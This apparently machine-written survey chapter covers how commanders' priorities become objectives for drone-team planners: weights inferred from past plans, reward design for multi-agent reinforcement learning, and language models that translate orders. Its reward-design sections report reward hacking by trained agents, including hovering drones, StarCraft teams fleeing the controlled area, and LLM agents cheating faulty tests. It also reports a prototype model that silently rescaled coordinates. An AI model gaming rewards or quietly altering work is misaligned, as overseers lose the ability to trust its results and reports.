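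They tested this on a training game in which players protect a ship by launching decoys. A player gains 10,000 points for each missile stopped and loses 5,000 for each hit and 25 to 1,000 for each decoy. The full record had 311 games by 35 players, ranging from people with general knowledge of the problem to professionals. The test used 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. For each scenario, the software learned from one successful game in each of the other 15.

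The software averaged 87,540 points to the players' 74,728 and beat their average in 12 of the 16 scenarios. However, it had learned only from successful games, while the players' average included their failures. The test shows that software imitating 15 good games outscores the average player, which is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the software outscored the people it imitated.

The game's points formula was also known from the start, so the software learned to play well under a given objective and didn't have to infer one. Its ranking rule contains no numerical trade-off that an officer could inspect or change. If decoys became scarce, an officer could raise a formula's penalty for using them, but the ranking rule would probably need new examples.

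Gombolay and colleagues also used the learned rule to give an exact solver a starting plan. The solver then found the optimal plan 6.7 times faster on average. This is a safer use of the record because the solver still ranks plans by the written formula, so bad habits in the record would lengthen the search without making the final plan worse.

### Learned weights checked with a planner

Few studies compare inferred weights with what the planners themselves say. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, a study of how planners at a Dow chemical plant schedule eight products on one production unit. An interview with a planner produced a list of possible objectives, of which they modelled seven. They then inferred the weights from 50 past plans and tested the predictions on 20 others, repeating this for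 five random splits of the data.

Afterwards, they put 11 conclusions to an expert planner, who confirmed nine. The most surprising conclusion was that the cost of holding stock had a weight of zero. The expert said the planners never calculate this cost and instead keep stock within target ranges. Holding cost was the only objective with a known price, and a model that minimised it alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept.

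The expert rejected two conclusions. The first was that stock levels matter more at the end of a production run than at the start. The expert said that planners consider both, and that if either mattered more, it would be the start. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights vary over the planning period, stock levels at the start received more weight than those at the end, consistent with the expert's view.

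The second was that planners balance idle time against stock levels. According to the expert, planners almost never idle the plant on purpose, so the weight on avoiding gaps in production should have been much higher. But the past plans contained a few short gaps, and a model that has to reproduce gaps can't penalize them heavily. Dixit and colleagues don't know what caused the gaps.

Nine out of eleven is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the method works. Nobody asked the planners for numerical weights beforehand, so the interview tested which objectives matter more, not how much of one planners would trade for another. Only one person judged the conclusions, and may have agreed too readily because they already sounded plausible.

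### Reasons missing from the record

Inferred weights can be wrong when the record omits a constraint on the planner's choice. Suppose a commander chose four junctions over the radar because the only camera that could identify the radar was being repaired. If the record leaves out the repair, the software will infer that the radar is worth at most four junctions, even though the commander couldn't have chosen the radar that day. An unrecorded order from headquarters would have the same effect.

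The inequalities should cover only feasible plans, but software often lacks some of the constraints that determine feasibility. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026), a paper on log transport, notes that often far fewer plans are workable than the optimization model allows. Staff therefore reject or substantially change some plans that satisfy the model's constraints.

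Gombolay and colleagues applied their method to a hospital maternity ward, training it on more than 3,000 decisions by seven experienced nurses in a simulation. Fifteen other nurses then judged its advice. They accepted 88% of the recommendations it rated highly and rejected 88% of those it rated poorly. Some of the highly rated recommendations they rejected concerned a room with the ward's only cardiac monitoring equipment. The software had no data about the equipment, so it sometimes recommended a less suitable room for patients with heart problems.

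More data would not have fixed this, since extra records help mainly with random errors. In another test by Gombolay and colleagues, the software learned from 15 schedules by a simulated expert who made random errors 20% of the time, and it was right at least 90% of the time on average. But if a unit always checks the same road first out of habit, the record looks consistent and the software will treat the habit as a priority.

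Priorities can also change during the period the record covers. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes that many methods still assume they stay fixed. If a commander becomes more careful with drones as the fleet shrinks, such a method would infer a single weight on drone losses, too high for a full fleet and too low for a depleted one. Dixit and colleagues similarly treat several planners as one decision-maker, so real differences between the planners look like errors.

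Arshid and colleagues avoid most of these problems because their drone swarm learns from plans made by a program, which aren't affected by bad days or unrecorded orders. The program's formula includes weights for workload balance, obstacle avoidance and collision avoidance. However, the designers chose these weights, so learning from the plans reveals nothing about a commander's priorities.

### Different weights, same past choices

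Even a complete, error-free record of past choices may fit several sets of weights. Suppose all of a unit's drones fly at 1 km per minute, and its commander always picks the plan with the least flying. Weights that count only distance would fit every choice, as would weights that count only flying time or any mixture of the two.

The unit then receives a faster drone, which flies 2 km per minute but is based farther away. For the next target, the old drone would fly 20 km in 20 minutes and the new one 30 km in 15 minutes. The distance weights select the old drone and the time weights select the new one, and the record of past choices gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

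Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that, in machine learning, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls recovering rewards from demonstrations inherently ill-posed.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake from a demonstration in one kitchen. If the robot only ever works in that kitchen, any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. In a different kitchen it may have new options, and two rewards that produced the same behaviour in the first kitchen can lead to different behaviour.

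In general, the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that every reward has a counterpart that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can assign any value to actions whose effects differ in the new environment. In practice, considering only a short list of plausible objectives rules out the strangest counterparts, but it doesn't help choose between distance and time, since both are plausible.

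Testing the weights on held-out past plans doesn't reveal the problem either, because those plans come from the same conditions. A better precaution is to keep several sets of weights that fit the record and compare the plans they produce for the new situation. If the plans differ, someone should ask the commander.

### Choosing the next question

A record of past choices narrows the weights only where missions happened to offer close choices. If the radar's weight is between 4 and 6 junctions, the software can ask the planner to choose between the radar and five junctions. Whichever the planner picks, the software can then predict every choice between one radar and a whole number of junctions, except an exact tie. It can also ask about the 20 km and 30 km flights before the faster drone arrives.

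With such *active preference queries*, the commander only has to choose between two plans rather than give weights directly. Wilde and colleagues use them for a team of robots monitoring protected areas. Each question compares the user's favourite plan so far with a new one. To choose the new plan, the software looks for weights that fit the earlier answers and make the current favourite do as badly as possible.

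They tested this on a map with 17 real protected areas and two robots, and on random maps with 20 areas and four robots. The simulated users picked the better of two random plans 84% of the time. The table shows the value of the final plan after 20 questions, as a percentage of the value the same planning method achieved with the true weights.

| How the software chose questions | Real areas | Random areas |
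|---|---|---|
| Largest possible regret | 95% | 89% |
| Most information expected from the answer | 82% | 70% |
| Random, guided by earlier answers | 75% | 72% |
| Random | 68% | 68% |

On the real map, the regret method reached 82% after two simple questions. After 12, its plans were as good as those made when the user gave an exact value for every area but didn't say how quickly repeat visits lose value.

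However, the simulated users had fixed weights of exactly the form the software was designed to infer. A commander may instead have a strict ranking of priorities, or no stable weights. The simulation can't show whether a person could compare two sets of routes for a whole team 20 times without tiring or changing their mind.

Software can also combine records with questions. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes an earlier method that roughly estimates a person's reward function from demonstrations, then refines the estimate by asking questions. For a drone unit, past missions could supply the 4-to-6 range, and one question could settle the case of five junctions. If an answer contradicts the record, the software shouldn't automatically prefer the answer, because the commander gave it about an imaginary mission, whereas the recorded choices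 put real drones at risk.

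## Rewards for drone teams that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, designers set the weights in a reward and the drones learn by trial and error which decisions to make, whereas inverse optimization infers the weights from decisions.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* is the version for teams. In a simulator, each drone observes its surroundings, takes an action such as flying 3 metres north, and receives a number, the reward. A *policy*, usually a neural network, chooses the actions. After each batch of simulated missions, the training software adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Each drone's policy should maximise the expected value of

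$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. As Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and they are all changing as they learn.

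### Priorities as reward terms

The reward is usually another weighted sum. *RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for formation, navigation and mission completion, and subtracts penalties for interference and collisions. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives a weight of 0.3 to the result of the fight, 0.4 to good positioning and 0.3 to avoiding missiles.

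As with kilometres and minutes, the weights mean little without the scales of the terms they multiply. Position has the largest weight here, but the result scores +1000 or −1000 once, at the end, so a victory adds 300 after weighting. If a perfect position earned 1 per step before weighting, it would take 750 steps to add as much.

The discount factor also sets a priority. Suppose a drone earns 1 per step for each target in view. It is watching one target and could reach a place with two targets in ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and leaving about 7, so the drone stays. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying is worth 20 and leaving about 24, so it leaves. Both values are common, and an engineer may choose between them just to make training stable.

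A learner may not follow the weights it has. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when training adds up two rewards, the policy can end up optimizing only the easier one. The actions that earn the easy reward improve fastest, so the learner tries them more often and they improve further. The analysis isn't specific to drones, but a drone team might learn to hold a neat formation long before it learned to find hidden targets, and then stop looking for them.

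### Behaviour that nobody listed

A task planner chooses among plans built from listed tasks. In the radar example, it could send the drone to the radar or the junctions, but it couldn't make the drone fly in circles, because that wasn't a listed task. A learning drone chooses its movements directly. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025), each drone has nine possible moves at each of 30 steps, so there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences per drone.

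Training tries only a tiny fraction of these, but it runs for many steps and concentrates on whatever has scored well so far. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each side for 5 billion simulated steps, and the whole process took about five and a half hours on one computer. If a drone exploits a gap in the formula by accident, even occasionally, training can make it do so regularly.

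A constant penalty at each step can make crashing score better than continuing the mission. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) rewards a reconnaissance swarm for each newly seen map cell and subtracts a constant at every step to discourage stalling. If every mission lasts equally long, the constant lowers every policy's undiscounted total by the same amount and can't change which is best. But suppose a crash ends the mission and subtracts 50, each new cell adds 1, and each step subtracts 1. With 100 steps left and only 30 unseen cells, the total for flying on is at most 30 − 100 = −70, ignoring discounting, so crashing right away scores higher.

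### Hovering over the first target

Suppose a commander wants a drone to find as many targets as possible in 12 minutes. The drone finds one after 2 minutes and would find another every 3 minutes if it kept searching. In that case, each target would stay in view for 10 seconds. The table leaves out discounting.

| Reward | Hover over the first target | Keep searching, find four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every second a target is in view | 600 | 40 |
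| 100 for the first detection of each target | 100 | 400 |
| Both | 700 | 440 |

With the first reward, early flights that happen to linger over a target score far more than those that move on, so the drone learns to hover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes a drone that similarly hovers near the users it serves to collect a coverage reward while its battery drains dangerously.

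Rewarding only first detections removes the reason to hover. But if the software deletes its record of a target that has left the drone's view and later counts it as new, the drone can collect the reward of 100 repeatedly by leaving and coming back. The first-detection reward would also be wrong for a commander who wants to know where the targets are now, since the drone leaves each target once it finds it. Valianti and colleagues want their drones to keep intruders in view, so they reasonably count the targets in view at every step.

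A commander who wants drones to both search and track has to decide how many seconds of tracking a detection is worth. In the last row of the table, the drone keeps searching only if a detection is worth more than about 187 seconds of tracking.

### Which drone earned the reward?

With a shared reward, every drone receives the team's score. This matches the team's purpose but makes it hard for a drone to learn which of its own actions helped. This is known as the *credit assignment* problem. For example, if drone B finds a new target while drones C and D each lose one, the team's score falls by 1, so B receives a lower reward despite its good move.

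The *difference reward* gives each drone only what it added:

$$D_j = G - G_{-j}$$

$G$ is the team's score, and $G_{-j}$ is what the score would have been without drone $j$. The table gives an example with two drones and two targets, where the team scores 1 for each target that at least one drone can see.

| Situation | Shared reward for each drone | Difference reward, A | Difference reward, B |
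|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch the same target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A watches a target, B sees nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each watches a different target | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When drones A and B both watch one target, the shared reward makes both look useful. The difference reward gives each drone zero, because the other would still see the target without it. If B leaves, A's reward rises to 1, so A has a reason to stay.

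At any step, $G_{-j}$ doesn't depend on what drone $j$ does, so an action that raises the drone's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. The difference reward is close to the marginal gain that drones bid in an auction, and it gives no value to a backup drone. A commander who wants two drones on an important target in case one fails has to include the backup's value in the team's score.

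Valianti and colleagues compared the two rewards in a simulated 50-metre square with two intruders and either two or four pursuers. They trained the pursuers for 100,000 short missions and repeated the experiment 20 times. Pursuers trained with the difference reward learned faster and ended with better results, especially in teams of four, where each drone's shared reward depends on three others. They reached about 90% of the best possible score, which is impressive because calculating that score requires knowing the intruders' paths in advance.

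A simpler option is to reward each drone for its own work. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) tested this in simulated inspections, where a mission succeeded only if the drones finished every task and all had enough battery to return. With individual rewards, at least 80% of missions succeeded, and performance held up better than with a shared reward as the area and the team grew. Each drone also got a collective reward when the team finished all the tasks, so its reward still depended partly on the others' work.

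Selmonaj and colleagues tested a reward that added half of a teammate's reward to each aircraft's own in simulated two-against-two air combat. It gave the worst results of the three rewards they compared. One type of aircraft earned more in training and the other less, possibly because the weaker type became "lazy" and relied on its teammate's successes.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

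If the only reward is for reaching a distant target, an untrained drone may never receive it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. These added rewards can encourage behaviour that doesn't help the mission. For example, if a drone earns one point for every kilometre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect points forever by flying back and forth.

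*Potential-based shaping*, introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for example minus the distance to the target in kilometres, and adds the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the drone moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a drone 10 km away gets 1.45 for moving a kilometre closer, 0.5 for staying put and −0.45 for moving a kilometre away, so it has immediate guidance.

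Over a whole flight, though, all of the guidance except the starting potential cancels out, because each step adds the potential of the state the drone enters and the next step subtracts it. The discounted total is therefore $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 10 here. The drone gets those 10 points whether it flies straight to the target, waits or circles. Since every policy gains the same amount, the best one stays the best, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also explains.

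This holds only if the potential depends on the state and not on the action. If missions end, the potential at the end must also be zero, or the drone gets extra credit for where it stops. The shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If the formula uses 1 and the algorithm uses 0.95, flying a kilometre towards the target and back forever earns about 0.5 points in total, far less than the 8 points for flying straight there. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used this same mismatch in most of its experiments and found that it made little practical difference.

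For teams, the guarantee concerns *Nash equilibria*, sets of policies in which no drone can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, and that any other form of shaping can change them in some games. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), which uses shaping to reward each agent's contribution, potential-based shaping still preserves them if the potential changes during training. But a team may have several equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can affect which one the team learns. *SAT-MARL* therefore warns that shaping may improve or worsen performance.

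Shaping also can't repair a bad reward. If hovering over the first target was the best policy before, it still is.

Another option is to leave out the guidance and reward only the result. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones only for winning a race. These drones outperformed drones trained alone with a reward for progress along the course, and they also learned to overtake and block. However, the two groups differed in both their reward and whether they had opponents. A race also always has a winner, so some drone always earns the reward. According to the air-combat paper with the 1000-point result, rewarding only the result often makes training unstable and exploration very inefficient.

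### Strategies the designers didn't want

Gavin and Bronz trained three drones carrying nets to catch a fourth. The pursuers had learned to avoid the walls because they lost 30 points for crashing or leaving the arena and earned only 10 for a catch. The fleeing drone learned to exploit this by staying close to the walls. The designers responded by penalising the fleeing drone, but not the pursuers, for entering a buffer zone along each wall.

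They also gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, so that the drones would learn to chase and evade instead of forcing crashes. A pursuer's crash still helped the fleeing drone because it ended the chase. When the strongest evader faced pursuers that had trained against a single scripted opponent, a pursuer crashed in 84% of the 10,000 test flights.

Selmonaj and colleagues found a worse failure when they trained aircraft to escape. Their basic reward contained only penalties, including 2 points for being destroyed and 5 for leaving the area. Adding a bonus of 0.1 points for every step an aircraft spent more than 13 km from its opponents led to more defeats. Requiring high speed for the bonus made the results even worse, and replays showed the aircraft leaving the area more often.

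Selmonaj and colleagues explain that an aircraft could collect enough bonuses to end with a positive total even if it was destroyed. That can't be the whole explanation, because an aircraft that survives keeps collecting bonuses and scores more. But the bonus does make some risks worthwhile. A manoeuvre that raises the chance of destruction by 5 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected penalty, and the bonus for a single extra step at long range is enough to offset that, not counting any later bonuses the aircraft might lose.

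In another experiment, they penalised friendly fire more heavily. The aircraft hit their teammates less often but became more cautious, and more fights ended in a draw. Whether this is a failure depends on how many draws the commander would accept to save a friendly aircraft.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Two describe teams trained on battles in StarCraft II around 2019. In one, the teams were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The teams let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In the other, the teams learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently, so the reward kept rising.

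In 2023, an officer told a widely repeated story about a simulated US Air Force drone that attacked its operator for withholding permission to strike. The officer later said it was a thought experiment, so it doesn't belong with these cases.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes EUREKA, a method in which GPT-4 read a simulator's source code and a description of the task, wrote a reward, and revised it using the training results. The rewards matched or beat those written by human experts.

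*From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (2026) uses a language model to evolve the deployment of a drone team for wireless communications. Using training results to revise a reward can fix its errors, but only if the results measure what the commander wants. If they count seconds of tracking, for example, the revised reward may only make the drones better at hovering.

### Constraints, varied opponents and watching the flights

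Some rules work better when they are enforced outside the reward. Valianti and colleagues' software prevents a drone from choosing a move that would take it out of the area, so no bonus can make leaving worthwhile. The StarCraft designers likewise fixed the boundary itself, so the built-in AI could no longer take over. Selmonaj and colleagues instead relied on a 5-point penalty for leaving the area, which 50 steps of bonus would cancel.

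Agents can break a written prohibition, so it doesn't work as a constraint. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), language-model agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Only 7% of agents working alone did so anyway, compared with 33% in the first round of a team experiment. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. These agents weren't being trained, but the result suggests that a written ban is weak when the scoring rule favours breaking it.

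Training against varied opponents also helps prevent policies that work only in familiar situations. Pursuers trained on one scripted opponent caught Gavin and Bronz's strongest evader 3.5% of the time. Pursuers trained against a growing collection of past opponents, with more practice against the hardest, caught it 88.4% of the time. Testing only against the scripted opponent would have hidden most of this difference, because the first group caught that opponent 65% of the time and the second group 88%.

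Designers also have to watch what the drones do. In the StarCraft study, the reward was rising as planned, so the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the battles. The textbook with the hovering drone advises recording actual task performance separately from the reward. For a search mission, this could include the number of different targets found and the battery left at the end.

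None of this is a complete solution. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. They tested countermeasures that reduced reward exploitation by at most 54.6% under controlled conditions, and they expect more difficulty in practice.

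### From simulation to flight

Flying skills often carry over from simulation, with some loss. In *ASTER* (2026), a drone carrying a hanging load reached top speeds within 6% of those in simulation, but took 37% longer to fly a single loop and 9% longer to fly a double loop. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a drone's success rate at flying through a moving gap fell from 99.3% in the training simulator to 81% in a more realistic one. Two of the ten real flights with usable video failed.

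The choice of reward and opponents can affect how much performance drones lose between simulation and real flight. Pasumarti and colleagues' racing drones, which trained against opponents, transferred to real flight more reliably than drones trained alone with a reward for progress, though both used the same simulator and hardware.

A successful flight doesn't prove that the simulator was right, however. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flights that successfully intercepted stationary virtual targets. An error in the simulator's equations, found only after those flights, had made the simulated aircraft counteract an extra force in every turn.

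There is much less evidence from real flights for drone teams or for drones facing an opponent. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew one real pursuer against a simulated evader in an indoor arena 8 metres wide, where cameras tracked the pursuer's exact position. Gavin and Bronz report only simulation results for their three-drone team, and every pursuer in the simulation knows the evader's position and velocity. The evader also trained with a penalty for flying near the walls, and a real intruder would have no such reason to avoid them.

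## Language models that turn orders into planning objectives

A language model can also write the objective for a conventional planner. Usually, the model reads a plain-language order and fills in a structured file of tasks, priorities, deadlines and limits. A program checks the file, and a solver or an auction then computes the allocation. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026), a benchmark for language agents that plan for several drones, notes that most earlier studies assumed somebody had already defined the objective.

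Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, use this design for sightseeing trips, which resemble a mission for one drone because the planner has to choose which places to visit within a time limit. The user describes what they like, and GPT-4 gives each place a score from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. A map service supplies the travel times, and the user types in the time limit. A solver then finds the route with the highest

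$$1.0 \times \text{total score} \;-\; 0.1 \times \text{total time}$$

The language model writes the scores, but the designers fixed how much a point is worth relative to time. If the software measures time in hours, as its prompts do, one extra point outweighs up to ten more hours, so time only breaks ties, as the designers intended.

Kuroki and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same 24 problems to solve directly. Its routes averaged a total score of about 28, compared with 38 for the solver's, and one exceeded the time limit. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver can also prove that no other plan scores higher.

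*Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2025) divides the work further in a system for factory robots. One language model extracts the constraints from a vague description, the system checks them against a knowledge base, and a smaller model writes the code for the solver. Both models can run locally.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) interprets spoken commands by combining speech recognition with Rnj1, a small language model that runs on a local computer. For each command, the model records an action, the drone or team assigned to it, any details such as a location, and its confidence. The record has no entry for priority or acceptable risk.

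### Watch the bridge first

Suppose a commander gives two drones this order: "Watch the bridge first, keep the relay drone safe, check the junctions if time allows." The camera drone has an hour at the scene, and each of the four junctions takes 15 minutes. The relay drone passes the pictures back. A language model might write

$$\max\; b + w\,n - c\,\ell \quad \text{subject to} \quad b + 15n \le 60, \quad \ell \le \ell_{\max}$$

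where $b$ is the number of minutes spent watching the bridge, $n$ is the number of junctions photographed and $\ell$ is the chance of losing the relay. A minute at the bridge has a weight of 1, since only ratios matter. The order gives the model the terms of this formula but none of the other numbers.

| Phrase | What the order supplies | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch the bridge first" | A task and a place | How long to watch, and whether "first" means earlier or more important |
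| "keep the relay drone safe" | A reason to limit or penalise the relay's risk | The acceptable risk $\ell_{\max}$, the price $c$, or both |
| "check the junctions if time allows" | An optional task | The value $w$ of a junction in minutes of watching the bridge |

If the model sets $w$ to 10, an hour at the bridge scores 60 and four junctions score 40, so the drone watches the bridge for the whole hour. If it sets $w$ to 20, the junctions score 80 and the drone never goes to the bridge. The two options tie at $w = 15$, the only value at which the plan can include both the bridge and the junctions.

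"If time allows" suggests that the commander expects the watch to end at some point. A strict ranking could express this by having the drone watch the bridge for a set time and then photograph as many junctions as possible. If the set time is 30 minutes, the drone photographs two junctions, but the order doesn't specify that time either.

The formula also leaves out the sequence of tasks. Suppose a convoy will reach the bridge in half an hour. If "first" means more important, the drone can photograph two junctions and still be at the bridge for the convoy. If "first" means earlier, the drone has to go to the bridge immediately, and the planner needs a constraint on start times, since raising the bridge's weight wouldn't have the same effect.

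"Safe" is just as unclear. Suppose the relay has a 2% chance of being shot down if it hovers nearby and a 0.5% chance if it stays behind a hill. Its signal is weaker behind the hill, so the camera drone has to keep flying back to transmit and gets 40 minutes at the bridge instead of 60. With no junctions in the plan, the nearby position scores higher unless the penalty for losing the relay exceeds 20/0.015, or about 1,333 minutes of watching. A risk limit of 1% rules out the nearby position whatever the penalty.

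A staff officer would face the same gaps but might be able to fill them from a briefing or by asking. Designers can also let a language model prompt the user for the missing information. Otherwise, the model has to fill in numbers that look reasonable.

### Models that plan the mission themselves

Some systems have no separate planner. In *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets a position for every drone, then checks at regular intervals whether the team is still doing what the operator asked. A conventional controller keeps the drones in formation. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the controller's errors in following the positions it receives, but the proof doesn't establish that those positions match the order. The system also has no objective function where a commander could look up how much risk the model accepts.

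*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that falls between the two designs. A language model first turns the order into a file with entries for the task, target, priority, constraints and area. The priority is meant to settle conflicts over resources. But the same model then divides the work among the drones and writes the flight code, so the priority never becomes a weight in a solver.

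In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) let six language models control ten simulated drones directly, by calling functions such as "take off" and "go to". In one mission, the model had to collect sensor readings, then irrigate a field if the average humidity was below 57% or the temperature above 30°C. A few lines of ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time, but GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each made the right decision in only 40% of runs, even though each collected all the readings in 90%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to skip irrigation that was required.

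*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) moved the allocation out of the language model after a similar problem. In the prototype, the models wrote the allocation code, and one of them rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. In the final version, the model chooses the places to inspect, and a fixed program divides them among the drones so that the longest route stays short. The designers chose this min-max objective, so an operator who asked for the least total flying would presumably get the same allocation.

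### Many trials, few orders

The table summarises the main tests with drone teams, all of them simulated.

| Study | Language models | Orders | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameri and colleagues | Rnj1 | 10,000 rounds of synthetic spoken commands | Action and drone both correct: 70% with clean audio, 63% with noise | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen-14B-Chat | One mission in 10 scenes, 100 trials per method | 94% with human review, 62% without | 463 s per mission with review, 387 s without |
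| Iannoli and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.2 and GLM 4.7 | Four missions, 10 runs per model | Best model in each mission: 60–100% | About 250 s for GLM 4.7 to cover an area |
| Sautenkov and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max | Four sentences, 255 missions | 96% | Median of 135–180 s for computation, by model |

Ameri and colleagues count correctly parsed commands as successes, while the others count completed missions. None of the tests measures whether the drones followed the commander's priorities.

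Sautenkov and colleagues also used only four fixed sentences as orders, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire," across 255 missions that varied the map, the number of drones and the language model. The results are good evidence that the system can find places on a map, but weak evidence that it can interpret a new order. Five of the 11 failures occurred because the model chose no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its image software didn't report it.

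Ji and colleagues likewise repeated one mission, in which one drone mapped the area, another searched for survivors and a third relayed their signals. The instructions gave exact limits, such as keeping the relay within 400 metres of the other drones, so the model didn't have to decide how much risk to the link was acceptable. The same language model without the added knowledge and examples succeeded 11% of the time.

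Human review raised the success rate from 62% to 94%, but half of the failures without review involved wind zones that appeared after take-off. Reviewers could use weather alerts to steer the drones away from these zones. The improvement shows the value of new information during a mission, but it is little evidence of whether people would notice a badly chosen priority.

In the area-coverage mission of Iannoli and colleagues, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of runs with a planning tool and in 100% without one. The success criteria differed, so these rates don't show that it planned better alone. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned point and land safely. Without it, a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided.

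Language models now carry out basic drone commands fairly reliably. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested 22 language models through one interface, with five trials per case. Most models completed take-offs, surveys and returns to the launch point nearly every time. The cheaper models and those with reasoning switched off had more trouble uploading a complete mission.

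Voice commands are less reliable. Ameri and colleagues used synthetic speech in 11 accents, dropped the drone's name from 15% of commands and garbled some others. Instructions for correcting misheard words, such as "drone too" for "drone two", raised accuracy on noisy audio from 42% to 63%. Even then, the rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as aborting the mission, was 7% with clean audio and 15% with noise. The proposed design would have the operator confirm every critical command, which should catch many of these errors.

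Computing times of two to three minutes are acceptable before take-off but slow for changes in flight. In the experiment where operators could select only one objective at a time, they changed it about every 42 seconds. However, the times Sautenkov and colleagues report include simulating the flight and analysing the pictures, so translating the order alone would take less.

### Errors that pass the parser

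A parser, a program that checks whether a file has the required form, can reject a file with a missing deadline, a drone that doesn't exist or a word where a number should be. *One For All* (2025), a mission planner for farm robots, constrains the language model's output this way with a formal template. Ameri and colleagues allow only 13 actions and nine names of drones or teams, and anything else triggers a request for clarification.

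For the bridge order, a parser accepts both $w = 10$ and $w = 20$ because both are valid numbers, but with $w = 20$ the drone never visits the bridge. The shifted routes in Sautenkov and colleagues' prototype were a similar error, since a parser would also accept the rescaled coordinates as valid.

Designers can add checks on the meaning of a model's output, though these catch only the mistakes they anticipated. Sautenkov and colleagues discard sets of buildings that lie in an evenly spaced row along one axis of the map, because the model has probably made them up. A planner for the bridge order could reject any plan that leaves out the task marked "first".

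Another option is to ask the user. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model turns a passenger's request into weights for a car's motion planner. The passenger sees a plain-language description of the change, without the numbers, and must confirm it before the car applies it. This can catch a misunderstood request, but a description such as "The bridge has priority and the junctions come last" could fit either value of $w$, and the commander would probably approve it both times. Showing the resulting plan would reveal the difference, since one value gives the bridge 60 minutes and the other gives it none.

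### Comparing the model's weights with the person's

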